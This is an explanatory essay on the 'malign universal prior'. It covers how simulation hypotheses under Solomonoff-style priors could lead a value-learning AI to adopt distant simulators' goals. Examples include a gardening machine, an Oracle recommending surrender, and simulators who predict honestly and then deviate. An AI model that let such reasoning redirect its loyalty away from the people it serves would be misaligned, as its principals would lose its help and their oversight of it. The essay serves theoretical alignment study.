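# Simulation hypotheses and the agent that must learn its utility function

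## Learning a utility function and judging hypotheses by simplicity

A value learner is an artificial agent that starts out not knowing what it should want and learns this from evidence, usually human behaviour. What it learns depends on what it believes about the source of that evidence. If it concludes that it is probably in a simulation run by someone whose values differ from those of the people it appears to serve, it may adopt the simulator's values instead, without making a logical error. The literature on this problem is small and consists mostly of forum posts and their comments. It draws on two older theories, one of how an agent can learn a goal and one of how it can weigh hypotheses by their simplicity.

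Suppose a machine looks after a garden and its only goal is to do what the owner wants. Through its camera it sees her water the tomatoes every morning and pull up the bindweed, and it concludes that she wants tomatoes and does not want bindweed. The machine only receives a stream of pixels, so this conclusion depends on an assumption about what produces them. If a woman with a garden produces them, the watering is evidence about her wishes. But every pixel also fits the hypothesis that a civilisation in another universe is computing the whole scene, including the owner, in order to influence machines of this kind. In that case the civilisation controls what the owner does, and the watering is evidence about its plans.

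### Inferring what to want

A utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for histories the agent should prefer. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler kind that maps states of the environment to real numbers. One of their examples is a chess program with utility 1 for a won board and −1 for a lost one. A programmer can write that function down, but it is far from clear that anyone could write one for a goal such as making humans happy, which is another of their examples.

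Designers can get around this with value learning, in which they leave the utility function unspecified and have the agent infer it. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala describes the hoped-for systems as AIs that learn human values and then try to act on them, but adds that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave a rule for how such an agent should choose. The agent holds a probability distribution over utility functions. Write h for a complete interaction history, meaning everything the agent observes and does up to some fixed end point. The agent picks the action a that maximises

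Σ_h P(h | past, a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The outer sum runs over the histories that might follow and weights each by its probability, given the past and the action. The inner sum gives the value of a history by averaging over the candidate utility functions U, weighting each by the probability it would have given that whole history, including the parts that have not happened yet.

A small example shows why that last detail matters. The gardening machine thinks the owner is equally likely to want tomatoes or flowers. Planting the right thing is worth 10, planting the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking her first subtracts 1. If the machine plants tomatoes now, it expects 5. If it asks, she answers "tomatoes" in half of the futures and "flowers" in the other half. In each future her answer settles which utility function applies, so the machine plants correctly and gets 10 − 1 = 9. Under Dewey's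 rule, the machine therefore asks. A machine that scored those futures by its present fifty-fifty beliefs would give each of them 5 − 1 = 4, which is less than the 5 it expects from planting now, so it would never ask.

So the rule gives the agent an incentive to learn, but it does not determine what the agent will learn. Everything the agent can learn about its goal depends on the term P(U | h), which the rule takes as given. In a table of agent designs, Everitt and Hutter list this distribution as what the designer of a value learner has to specify.

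Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-known concrete proposal for learning a utility function. It looks for the utility function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. In Bayesian form, the probability of a utility function given some behaviour is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone with that utility function would behave that way. Suppose a machine is learning whether a gardener cares most about tomatoes or flowers. She would go to the tomato bed first on 90% of mornings if she cared most about tomatoes, and on 30% if she cared most about flowers. If she goes there first on three mornings in a row, the odds for tomatoes rise by a factor of (0.9/0.3)³ = 27, which raises a probability of 50% to about 96%.

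The conclusion depends entirely on the two percentages, which come from a model of the person. The model assumes that there is a person, that she acts for her own reasons and that she can tell the two beds apart. With a different model, the same three mornings support a different conclusion.

Everitt and Hutter studied another way value learning can go wrong, which they call wireheading. An agent may tamper with its own sensors so that the evidence points to a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Their remedy restricts the agent to actions that do not shift, on average, its beliefs about the true utility function. This does not help with the gardener and the puppet, because their model contains only one principal, the party whose utility function counts, and the agent never has to work out who that is. A simulation hypothesis can also mislead an agent that has not tampered with its sensors.

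### Weighing hypotheses by length

To judge how likely it is that a woman with a garden produces the pixels, the agent needs a prior, a set of probabilities that it gives to hypotheses before it has seen anything. Most of the debate uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) credits it to Ray Solomonoff's papers of 1964 and 1978.

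Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a stream of observations. The prior gives a program p the weight 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. The probability of seeing a string x is the sum over all programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

One way to picture this is a computer that runs whatever program a series of coin flips spells out. A given n-bit program has probability 2^(−n). No valid program is the beginning of another, so the probabilities add up to at most one. After each observation, the agent drops every program that predicted something else and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

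Suppose two programs both reproduce everything the camera has shown so far, and one is 500 bits long and the other 510. Their weights are 2^(−500) and 2^(−510), so the longer program has 1/1,024 the weight of the shorter one. If no other program fits, the shorter one has about 99.9% of the probability and the longer one about 0.1%. The ten bits that make this difference are roughly the information in slightly more than one character of ordinary computer text.

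More observation will not change that ratio unless the programs at some point predict different camera images. If a simulator keeps reproducing the view of a real garden exactly, the machine's odds will stay the same however long it watches.

The universal prior has a strong guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* states that when an agent uses the prior to predict any deterministic computable binary sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. This guarantee applies to predicting pixels and does not carry over to the utility function, because no pixel ever reveals which utility function was right. An agent can predict its camera's output perfectly and still be wrong about whom it works for.

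Program length depends on the programming language, or strictly on the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Under the invariance theorems, switching machines changes the complexity of any string by no more than a constant, but that constant may well be larger than the ten-bit difference in the example. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes the choice of machine as a long-open question with no answer in sight. Anyone who claims that a simulation hypothesis beats its rival by a handful of bits is therefore also making a claim about the machine. The prior is also an idealisation, because no computer can calculate it exactly.

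### World descriptions and bridge rules

A program that prints what the camera sees has to describe a world, for instance by giving laws of physics and a starting state from which planets, gardens and owners eventually follow. It also has to pick out the bits in that world that are the agent's observations. The part that does this is the bridge rule.

Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), illustrates the division with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. The rule and the starting grid describe the world completely, but the program also needs an output channel to determine what it outputs. The channel could be one cell sampled at a particular frequency, the presence of some pattern in some region, or whether the total number of cells is odd or even. Each choice gives a different stream of bits from the same world, and the bits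 needed to specify that choice count towards the length of the program, just as the laws of physics do.

A Cartesian agent is one whose hypotheses are about its own inputs and outputs, so each hypothesis needs a bridge rule. The name refers to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses the universal prior and maximises a reward signal. A physicalist agent would not need bridge rules, because its hypotheses describe the world without singling out its own inputs. How an agent should model a world that contains it is an open problem, and researchers have tended to treat it separately from the problem of goals. For example, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* puts "Realistic World-Models" and "Value Specification"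 in separate parts of its agenda. The two problems are hard to separate in the case of the gardening machine.

The two stories about the garden correspond to two kinds of program. On the plain hypothesis, the agent is where it appears to be, in an unsimulated world with its apparent user. The world description gives the physics that produced the garden, and the bridge rule points to the camera. On a simulation hypothesis, a simulator (an agent or civilisation in another world) computes the agent's observations. The world description gives the physics of that other world, which may look nothing like ours, and the bridge rule points to where the computation outputs its results. There are many simulation hypotheses, one for each combination of outer world, simulator and bridge rule, and some of them might be short.

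The weights of these hypotheses pass straight into what the agent learns to want. The term that Dewey's rule leaves open breaks up as

P(U | h) = Σ_w P(w | h) · P(U | w, h)

where w ranges over hypotheses about the world. Suppose that under the plain hypothesis the evidence points to the owner's utility function, and under the simulation hypotheses to the simulator's. If the simulation hypotheses hold 0.1% of the probability, the simulator's utility function gets at most 0.1% by this route. If they hold 90%, it can get 90%, and the machine will mostly plan for the simulator while it watches a woman water her tomatoes.

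A simulator who wants this outcome has a motive to bring it about, even though no signal can pass between the two universes. In an acausal attack, a simulator gains influence over an agent it cannot physically reach, because the agent predicts that it is being simulated.

The word "attack" is open to dispute. Cole Wyeth writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he used to think it was the wrong word. He reasoned that if an ideal reasoner takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation whose masters may interfere, then it is right to do so, and people should too. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff's method does not inherently favour the hypothesis that an agent or predictor is doing the computing. The dispute matters less for a value learner than it might seem, because the owner of the garden loses the machine's help whether someone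 has fooled the machine or it has reasoned flawlessly from the prior it was given.

### How the idea developed

The idea of using simulations to influence an AI began as a defence. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed, on the SL4 mailing list and then on a blog, that people might deter a future hostile AI by giving it reason to doubt that its world was real. In a later post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), he noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar scheme in 2004. Elga's scheme was aimed at a human villain, Dr. Evil, and he had concluded, with some unease, that a rational villain would give in.

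Nelson's formal draft of October 2007 already contains most of the later machinery. In it, Alice and Bob both offer to build an AI, and a coin toss decides who gets to. Alice would build a friendly one, while Bob would mistakenly build AIXI, which would take over the world to protect its reward. Before the toss, Alice publicly promises that if she wins, her friendly AI will create a copy of Bob's AIXI, feed it the observations it would have had if Bob had won, and cut off its reward unless it leaves the inhabitants a reasonable degree of freedom.

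Once AIXI is running, it has two hypotheses left. Either Bob won and its world is real, or Alice won and it is the copy. The two programs contain the same physics and the same history up to the toss. They differ mainly in the instructions for finding AIXI's inputs and outputs, which amount to an early bridge rule. Nelson suggests that one program might search for the first powerful AI to exist, and the other for the second. The log-odds between the hypotheses then equal the difference in program length.

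Nelson sets the reward for good behaviour at 0.999 instead of 1, a loss of one thousandth. AIXI should therefore comply if it gives the simulation a probability above 0.001. Under the universal prior, it does so if the simulation program is no more than about ten bits longer than its rival, and replacing "first" with "second" might add fewer than ten bits.

Nelson thought the plan's chance of success was small, though not negligible given the stakes. He listed, as one of the things that could spoil it, designers who "somehow" program in an axiom that the AI's world is not a simulation. Some later writers wanted such an axiom as a protection, but programming it in turned out to be the hard part.

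The simulators in Nelson's scheme are on humanity's side, but those in Paul Christiano's version need not be. As nostalgebraist recounts in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign". Very short programs can describe universes with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. If the inhabitants of such a universe last long enough, they may work out that an agent somewhere is making predictions with the universal prior, and may arrange their universe's output to steer that agent. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* describes this from the inhabitants' point of view. In its version, our descendants spread through space, finish physics, and discover that their laws are extremely simple on some model of computation, perhaps a Turing machine with 22 states. They begin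 to suspect that they exist in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

Nostalgebraist has never found the argument convincing, and others have tried to repair the method of prediction. An early follow-up, *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes two problems. The first is that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can draw conclusions from the fact that someone is feeding a given string to a predictor, while Solomonoff's method cannot. The second is that a better method might draw those conclusions too, but would then face what the post calls "simulation warfare", in which civilisations spend resources on building many predictors and feeding them chosen strings, so that any one predictor has reason to think it is among them. New variants of the argument are still appearing, and abramdemski's index page *Malign Prior Arguments*,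 last updated in February 2026, lists one by David Matolcsi whose title calls Christiano's version "a special case of a simpler argument".

Christiano's argument targeted designs that depend on the universal prior. In the forum discussion of his post, a commenter argued that the problem extends beyond those designs and is worst for an agent that does not know its utility function, because a simulator can supply such an agent with imitation humans to learn from. In Nelson's deterrence, the simulators have to bargain with an AI that knows what it wants. If the AI is still learning its values, there may be nothing to bargain over.

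Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the danger in its most general form in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to start. The page credits Christiano with noticing the danger as a security problem and Nelson with a less general forerunner. Christiano replied in the comments that he did not want his name attached to the idea, because he thought the issue had been clear to a number of people before he wrote about it.

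The page gives three conditions under which the attack is expected to work. First, the AI reasons about the causes of its sense data. Second, it believes that distant superintelligences probably exist that care what happens in our part of the universe and reason about how their choices correlate with its predictions of them. Third, its goals refer to something in the environment that a change of belief can redirect. For example, an AI might be meant to do what its programmers want, where "programmers" means whatever causes the keystrokes it receives. Every value learner that studies a person through a camera or a keyboard meets the third condition. The other two concern what an AI would believe about the wider universe. On Arbital's account, the harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligences, not from anything they do directly.

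## Why a simulation hypothesis can look more probable than the plain one

A program that describes another universe, a civilisation in it and a garden inside that civilisation's computers need not be longer than a program that describes only the garden's own universe. Program length counts only what has to be written at the start, not what the program works out as it runs. If a few lines of physics lead to a civilisation that later decides to compute a garden, the program does not need to specify either one.

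Xu illustrates this with a made-up version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. For nearly any program, the shortest way to write it in the new language is therefore to type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put the rest, in ordinary Python, between quotation marks. Christiano argues that going through a second universe can save bits in the same way that going through a second language saves characters here.

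### Christiano's argument

In his 2016 post Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could run universes rich enough for intelligent life. Xu gives two reasons to think life is common among simple universes: the Game of Life produces very rich behaviour from tiny rules, and evolution is a fairly simple regularity that should turn up in many places. Once agents with goals exist in a hospitable universe, they will tend to spread, so late in its history they control much of what happens there.

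Some of these civilisations must also want to use their weight in the universal prior to influence other worlds. In one example, which Xu calls contrived, someone in another universe consults the prior about which program to write and run next. A civilisation that controlled the answer could bring itself into existence in that universe.

The inhabitants do not have to want this very much. In the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano points out that making the attempt with a probability of only 1% would reduce their weight by about 7 bits. Suppose their programs would outweigh the plain hypothesis by 1,000 to 1 if they always made the attempt. Those programs would then hold 99.9% of the probability. If the inhabitants made the attempt half the time, the odds would be 500 to 1 and the programs' share would be 99.8%. At 1%, the odds would be 10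 to 1 and the share about 91%.

Critics object that the project takes too much computing power. To know who uses the universal prior and for what, the inhabitants have to model a great many other universes, and they could use that computing power for things they value at home. Xu replies that the computation required is roughly fixed while the number of universes they could influence is large, and that civilisations in universes with abundant computing power may find it easy to model simpler ones. He concedes that if the way someone uses the prior depends on very precise details of history, the simulators need a very precise simulation, which takes more computing power. Whether a computable civilisation could carry out such reasoning at all is a separate dispute.

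The effort required matters less than it first seems, because the argument needs only a few civilisations to make it. Xu compares the argument to an existence claim. The prior is malign if a single simple universe contains an interested civilisation, even though most civilisations may be uninterested or too complicated to have much weight.

#### Finding a channel

To have any influence, the inhabitants must arrange parts of their own universe so that some short program that reads those parts prints the string they have in mind. Xu describes a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. We could control its output by moving iron. But the program is long, so it has very little weight, and a civilisation would look for places that take fewer bits to describe. In the Game of Life, these might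 be cells close to the ones that were alive at the start. A civilisation could also use many places at once.

Simulators may be unable to influence the simplest places a program could read from. A program that reads one particular cell from the first moment will have printed a vast number of bits before anyone evolves who could influence it. Xu reports Christiano's answer that the plain hypothesis has the same problem, since a garden camera does not exist at the first moment either. Both kinds of program need an instruction to start later, and that instruction can be short even when the starting time is a very large number. Xu also considers channels that are too fast, such as a cell read at every tick of the clock. Simulators could compute their message beforehand and then broadcast it. If their physics rules that out, they would use the simplest channel they can control.

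Michael Cohen raises a more basic objection in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. The inhabitants live on the work tapes of a Turing machine, where the computing happens. The machine prints its results on a separate output tape, which never affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants can never observe which features of their world, if any, determine the output. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, there is an equally probable one that prints a 0. In Cohen's example, 80 output instructions can each take three forms, so the inhabitants have no way to choose among 3^80 possible rules, which amounts to about 127 bits of uncertainty.

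Christiano agrees that the civilisation cannot know the rule, but thinks it only has to guess the rule more often than the makers of an ordinary camera do by accident. The uncertainty between 1 and 0 halves the chances for the civilisation and the camera makers alike. Nobody built the camera to be easy for a Turing machine to read, whereas a civilisation that is trying could write its message into the highest-energy events in its universe, into clumps of matter the size of stars, or into a quadrillion cameras. Christiano challenges Cohen to name a rule for reading the camera that Christiano cannot beat with a simpler rule for reading something the civilisation controls. He allows that an old camera has the advantages of coming earlier in history and sitting in a world with fewer other things that a program looking for interesting structure might pick out instead. He thinks both effects are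 small, but has no calculation to support this.

#### Predicting well and then deviating

A simulation hypothesis gains weight only if the simulators match the agent's observations exactly. They therefore predict honestly until an important decision comes up, then send whatever will push the agent toward the choice they want.

Xu argues that the inhabitants' choice to predict accurately at first and deviate later adds nothing to the length of their program. The program contains only the physics of the outer universe and a rule for reading the output. The inhabitants deviate because that serves their goals, so the program needs no extra instruction to switch to false predictions after, say, a million correct bits. If it did need one, an otherwise identical program without the instruction would be shorter and outweigh it.

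This still lowers the hypothesis's weight, because not every civilisation will make that choice. Cohen estimates the reduction at about 5 bits, or one civilisation in 32, which is far less than the objection supposes. He expects that most civilisations that try to control their output will do so because they fear their world will end if it prints a wrong bit, so they would not want to deviate.

Simulators can mislead a value learner more easily than they can mislead a predictor, because with a predictor they must send a false prediction at some point. They may never have to show the gardening machine a false image, since it takes its goal from whoever it believes is producing the images.

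### The price of the bridge rule

This matters only if the plain hypothesis is long. Its physics may well be short, but its bridge rule is probably long because it has to single out one camera in the whole universe. Kosoy's essay *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes the bridge rule as probably longer than the laws of physics. In his exchange with Cohen, Christiano asks what reading a recording on Earth would involve if our physics were the Game of Life. The program would have to find a piece of a hard drive that is moving quickly through space and read its magnetisation, which looks like a random pattern at the scale of single cells.

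Simulators do not have to describe the camera in these terms. They can search through the universes they care about for places where someone is about to use the universal prior for something important, and send what those people's instruments would record. The program still has to single out the gardening machine's camera, but only from among the simulators' targets. Christiano puts that cost at the logarithm, to base two, of the number of predictions they want to influence. If p is the chance that a civilisation makes the attempt, and N is the number of equally likely targets, the two lengths are roughly

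plain: physics + bridge rule

simulation: outer universe + output channel + log₂(1/p) + log₂ N

The comparison is sensitive to the number of targets, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose our physics takes 200 bits and the bridge rule 600, so the plain hypothesis takes 800. Suppose also that the outer universe and its channel together take 128 bits, that one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt (10 bits), and that there are 2^400 targets (400 bits). The simulation hypothesis then takes 538 bits, 262 fewer than the plain hypothesis, which is left with less than one part in 10^78 of the probability. With 2^700 targets, the simulation hypothesis takes 838 bits, 38 more than the plain hypothesis, which is then favoured by odds of more than 200 billion to one.

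Which hypothesis is more probable therefore depends almost entirely on whether there are fewer targets for the simulators to choose from than places for the bridge rule to pick out. There is good reason to think there are, because hardly any place in a universe contains someone making an important decision with this prior. But the simulators' targets are spread over every universe they care about, whereas the bridge rule only has to pick out a place in ours. Nobody has estimated either number well enough to settle the question.

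### Xu's estimates in bits

Xu does give figures for several other parts of the argument, most of them in bytes (8 bits each) or as fractions.

| Quantity | Estimate | In bits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | 32 to 48 | Shortest program he cites |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | 64 | Guess |
| Rule for reading the output | at most 2 bytes | at most 16 | Guess |
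| All three together | about 16 bytes | 128 | Sum of the above |
| Plausible range for that total | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 | Guess |
| Information in the agent's observations | at least a million bytes | 8 million | Guess |
| Simulators target only certain versions of the prior | a factor of a million to a billion | 20 to 30 | Guess |
| Simulators target only important decisions | a factor of 1,000 | 10 | Guess |

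Only the figure for the rules is based on something that can be counted. It comes from code golf, where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. Xu lists solutions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages and takes the smallest, because he argues that simulators will concentrate on versions of the prior in which their own universe is short. A friend who plays code golf told him that the 6-byte solution contains closer to 4 bytes of information. One reader followed the link and found a solution that appeared to be 32 bytes long, which would raise the total from 16 bytes to 42, or 336 bits.

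The guess about the starting pattern is much bolder. An eight-by-eight block takes 64 bits to specify, because each cell is either on or off. Xu notes that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever and that a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Neither pattern is anything like a mind, and he presents the step from these patterns to intelligent life as his own opinion.

The factor of a million to a billion comes from the choice of universal machine, since each machine gives its own version of the prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes a passage in which Christiano has the simulators look for people whose version of the prior puts a lot of weight on the simulators' own universe, because the simulators have the most leverage over them. If only one user in a million has such a version, the simulators can ignore the others and direct a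 million times more effort at that one. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. Xu writes that he is "not sure" about the fraction.

He suggests a defence that targets this factor directly. The designers could choose the machine by a rule that depends on very precise historical data, so that simulators could not easily predict which version was in use. If this worked, the simulators would lose 20 to 30 bits of advantage. Xu notes that it would fail against simulators who have the resources to reconstruct the history, or who can coordinate across universes.

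Xu reasons that an agent making an important decision has seen enough to know that it is using the universal prior, which version it is using, and that the decision matters. Very few programs fit all of that, and he guesses that those that do must be at least a million bytes long. The 16 bytes for a universe with life in it look negligible by comparison. A commenter objected that simulators compete with the true explanation of the data, which is much shorter than the raw data. Xu replied that the million bytes already referred to the shortest program that produces the data.

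But the plain hypothesis and the simulation hypotheses both have to account for the million bytes, so those bytes don't favor either. The relative probability of the hypotheses depends on their difference in length, as Cohen insists. An extra 128 bits is only 0.0016% of 8 million bits, but it still divides a program's weight by 2^128.

The two factors in the last rows of the table are worth 30 to 40 bits together, well short of 128. For a simulation hypothesis to be more probable, the bits that the plain hypothesis needs for physics and the bridge rule must make up the difference. Xu calls picking out the right data "likely to be a very complicated procedure" but gives no number for it. His estimates therefore show that a simulation hypothesis could have a short description, but not whether that description is shorter than the plain hypothesis of a camera in a garden.

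In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Cohen adds a competing hypothesis: a program that picks out data streams that matter to important decisions and prints them, with no civilisation involved. It would have the same short list of targets as the simulators, but nobody inside it would have an agenda. He estimates that this program takes 30 bits beyond the basics. For the simulators he allows 18 bits for life to arise, 18 for an output channel that has not yet started, 40 for a good guess about the channel, 15 for the decision to send important data streams, and 5 for the deviation. By his estimates, the simulators therefore need 96 bits, 66 more than the program.

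Christiano disputes nearly all of this. It seems to him far easier for a program to search for a pattern that a civilisation could build on purpose than for important predictors. He also notes that the last two items imply that only one civilisation in a million makes the attempt, which he finds "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible". Cohen lowered the 40 bits to 25, and his first impression was that the two kinds of search were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. His original ranges are also wide, for example 18 to 150 bits for the guess about the channel, and he meant them only as 50% intervals for what he would conclude after an hour's thought. Christiano and Cohen had both studied the argument closely, and they still disagreed by dozens of bits.

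### The same argument without the universal prior

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, believes the problem remains even without the universal prior, which no computer can calculate. In a review posted beneath *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she objects to Xu's view that the attack is partly a symptom of a strange prior, and uses a story to make her case.

You wake up in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards greet you as the Holy One and explain that they have summoned you to save their world, Bayaria, from creatures gnawing through the fabric of its cosmos. You feel a strong desire to help whoever summoned you. You soon understand Bayaria's physics better than its scholars do, and the repair looks easy. But you keep wondering why you are the Holy One and not one of the wizards, or a milkmaid in some village.

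To answer it, you develop metacosmology, the study of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life would want to simulate. You find that many simple universes contain civilisations inclined to simulate a world much like Bayaria. This does little to explain Bayaria's laws, which are simple anyway, but it explains very well why you see the world through the Holy One's eyes. Those civilisations would simulate her point of view and store it in the simplest parts of their universe they can control, in order to make her conclude that she is in a simulation. You decide that they truly summoned you, and you set about fulfilling their desires.

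The question about the milkmaid is the bridge rule in another form. Kosoy draws three conditions from the story: the agent must favour simple explanations, be Cartesian, and reason well enough to work out metacosmology. She thinks any powerful agent will inevitably favour simple explanations, and that it is very dangerous to rely on the agent being too weak for metacosmology. That leaves Cartesianism as the condition to remove.

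A commenter found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95% confidence, because the whole line of thought seemed so doubtful. Kosoy attributed this to nobody knowing any metacosmology yet, and asked the commenter to imagine that metacosmology explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. That would be real evidence, but it is unknown whether metacosmology could ever produce it. In the story, the simulation hypothesis explains nothing about physics and gains its advantage entirely from the agent's point of view.

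David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) at first ignores program length and counts copies instead. In his example, humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts what people will observe after a decision. During a crisis with a neighbouring alien civilisation, the humans ask it how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, the humans would win the war, and the aliens' demands are unjust.

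The Oracle then considers how easily someone could simulate just an Oracle at a moment like this and its inputs. There could be millions of such simulations for each real crisis, so it concludes that it is probably in one. It thinks the simulations are probably meant to sway real Oracles, and it judges that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values. It expects the simulators to show it a disappointed President if it recommends war and a satisfied one if it recommends surrender. So it predicts that the President will approve of surrender.

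In one example, a farmer whose planet now belongs to aliens objects that nobody would simulate a destitute farmer in detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed. The same evidence can support different conclusions about being in a simulation for a machine and for the people it serves, because simulators have a reason to create the machine's experiences and little reason to create the people's.

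Copies that take little compute to run also weaken the objection that the simulations would use too many resources. Arbital compares the resources needed for the simulations with everything an AI like ours could go on to control, which is far more. A distant superintelligence would prefer that the AI merely expect the simulations, without anyone having to run them. This would fail if the AI could predict that nobody would run them, so the superintelligence might have to run at least some.

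Counting Oracles works only if there are finitely many. An infinite universe contains infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so the Oracle needs a rule for weighting them. Weighting by description length leads back to Christiano's version, in which one simulation in an easily described place can count as much as millions of copies. Matolcsi finds it natural to give simple universes more weight but "very wacky" to do the same for moments within a universe. A friend who accepts the rule told him that humanity must have benefited its souls by creating the hottest object in the known universe, because moments near a conspicuous event are easier to describe. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt that a short bridge rule is evidence of anything, although Matolcsi has no better rule.

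How the simulators gain their weight also affects which defences could work. Kosoy's Holy One goes wrong because she is Cartesian. The conditions on Arbital instead include an AI that uses "naturalized induction or some similar framework", meaning it regards itself as part of the world it studies. If simulators gain weight by running many copies, removing bridge rules may not be enough.

### Whether rival simulators cancel out

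Civilisations want different things, so for every simulator who would push a decision one way, there might be another who would push it the opposite way. If they all foresee this, they may not try. Xu doubts that the balance would be even. Weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest universe with an interested civilisation may have more influence than all the others together, and few civilisations may care about any given decision. If a hundred equally strong ones did care, each could act with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the benefit on average. They might also reach agreements without communicating, by predicting what the others would accept. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that they would do this early, to avoid wasting resources on competition.

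The simulators' wishes would have to cancel almost exactly for the owner of the garden to get her way. Suppose simulation hypotheses hold 99% of the probability and the plain hypothesis 1%, and all the utility functions are on the same scale. If the simulators' weight is split evenly for and against digging up the tomatoes, their wishes cancel in Dewey's sum and the machine leaves the tomatoes alone, as the owner wants. If the split is 51 to 49 in favour, the difference is 2% of 99%, or 1.98%, which outweighs the owner's 1%, and the machine digs them up.

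On some questions, the simulators would all agree. Matolcsi points out, for example, that they share an interest in having us hand power to an AI that works out the values of all the likely simulators and then serves them.

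## Whether the argument survives limited computation and corrective feedback

No computer can calculate the universal prior, so nobody will ever build the agent that Christiano's argument describes. A real machine would have to use a substitute that takes less computation, and people would watch it and correct its mistakes. Either fact might remove the problem, because hypotheses about simulators might take too much computation for the machine to consider, or might lose weight each time one of their predictions failed.

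### What an approximation keeps

Calculating the prior exactly would require the output of every program, including those that run forever. A computer can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed the string so far. The total rises toward the true value, but the computer can never calculate how large the remaining error is.

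Defenders of Solomonoff's method treat the prior as an ideal that real systems should approximate. They also answer the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine by arguing that priors built on different machines will almost surely come to agree, given enough data. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that these two defences conflict.

His argument uses an old proof by Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method of prediction, a program can build a sequence by repeatedly running the method on the bits so far and adding whichever next bit the method gives the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never gives the actual next bit more than an even chance, and it gives the infinite sequence as a whole a probability of zero. Every computable approximation therefore rules out some pattern that a computer could produce.

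Two approximations may rule out different patterns, in which case the theorem guaranteeing that priors converge no longer applies to them. If the first gives positive probability to something the second has ruled out, it must also give positive probability to the two eventually disagreeing completely despite seeing the same data. Neth concludes that usable priors cannot be guaranteed to converge. The choice of universal machine and computational shortcut might therefore permanently affect what the gardening machine believes about simulations.

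A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is willing to replace the ideal with a version that considers only programs that are N bits long and finish within T steps, and gives them all equal weight. This version still favours simple programs. If a program uses only n of its N bits, then 2^(N−n) of the 2^N programs behave identically, and together they hold 2^(−n) of the weight.

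The bounded version also keeps a form of the prediction guarantee. Measure a predictor's loss on each observation as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. For any program in the set that needs k bits,

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of that program + k

This holds because the mixture gives every string at least 2^(−k) times the probability that the program gives it. If some 800-bit program predicts the garden perfectly, the mixture's total loss will never exceed 800 bits. Giving the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten bits to the loss, so the bound allows at most 80 errors of that size.

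The time limit also changes which hypotheses are available. Another commenter pointed out that our universe is extremely wasteful of computation, so the limit would exclude an exact simulation of the garden's physics and any simulation of the simulators. Only shortcuts would remain, such as rough models of physics or efficient prediction methods with their own priors. The first commenter did not see this as a problem, because most science outside particle physics consists of approximations.

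But a low total loss does not show that a program is harmless. If a program contains an agent with its own goals, the agent can predict well nearly all the time, keep the loss far below the bound and choose when to make its few errors. The first commenter also conceded that the bound assumes programs can only print predictions. On a physical computer, a program might tamper with the hardware.

### Whether simulators can understand what they steer

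Limits on computation also apply to the simulators. Nostalgebraist points out that the inhabitants of a computable universe cannot calculate the universal prior either, and cannot simulate anyone who does. They can only study a computable procedure that resembles it. They influence the true prior because their universe is one of the programs in the sum, but they cannot work out which influence they would want. They can work out how people will use a procedure that needs little computation, but anyone who wants an answer in reasonable time will favour fast programs over one that computes whole galaxies before it gets to a civilisation.

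The civilisation cannot get around this by simulating the user. Suppose a machine on Earth runs the civilisation's program and reads step one billion. To find out what the machine will do with that step, the civilisation simulates our universe, including the machine's run of the billion steps and everything around the machine. This takes more than a billion steps, so by the time the inhabitants see what the machine reads, step one billion is in their past and they can no longer change it.

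They could forecast instead of simulating. Nostalgebraist concedes that this might work for finding a channel, since someone who has read a channel once will probably read it again. Knowing what to write there is harder, because they would have to make forecasts about another world over an extremely long period.

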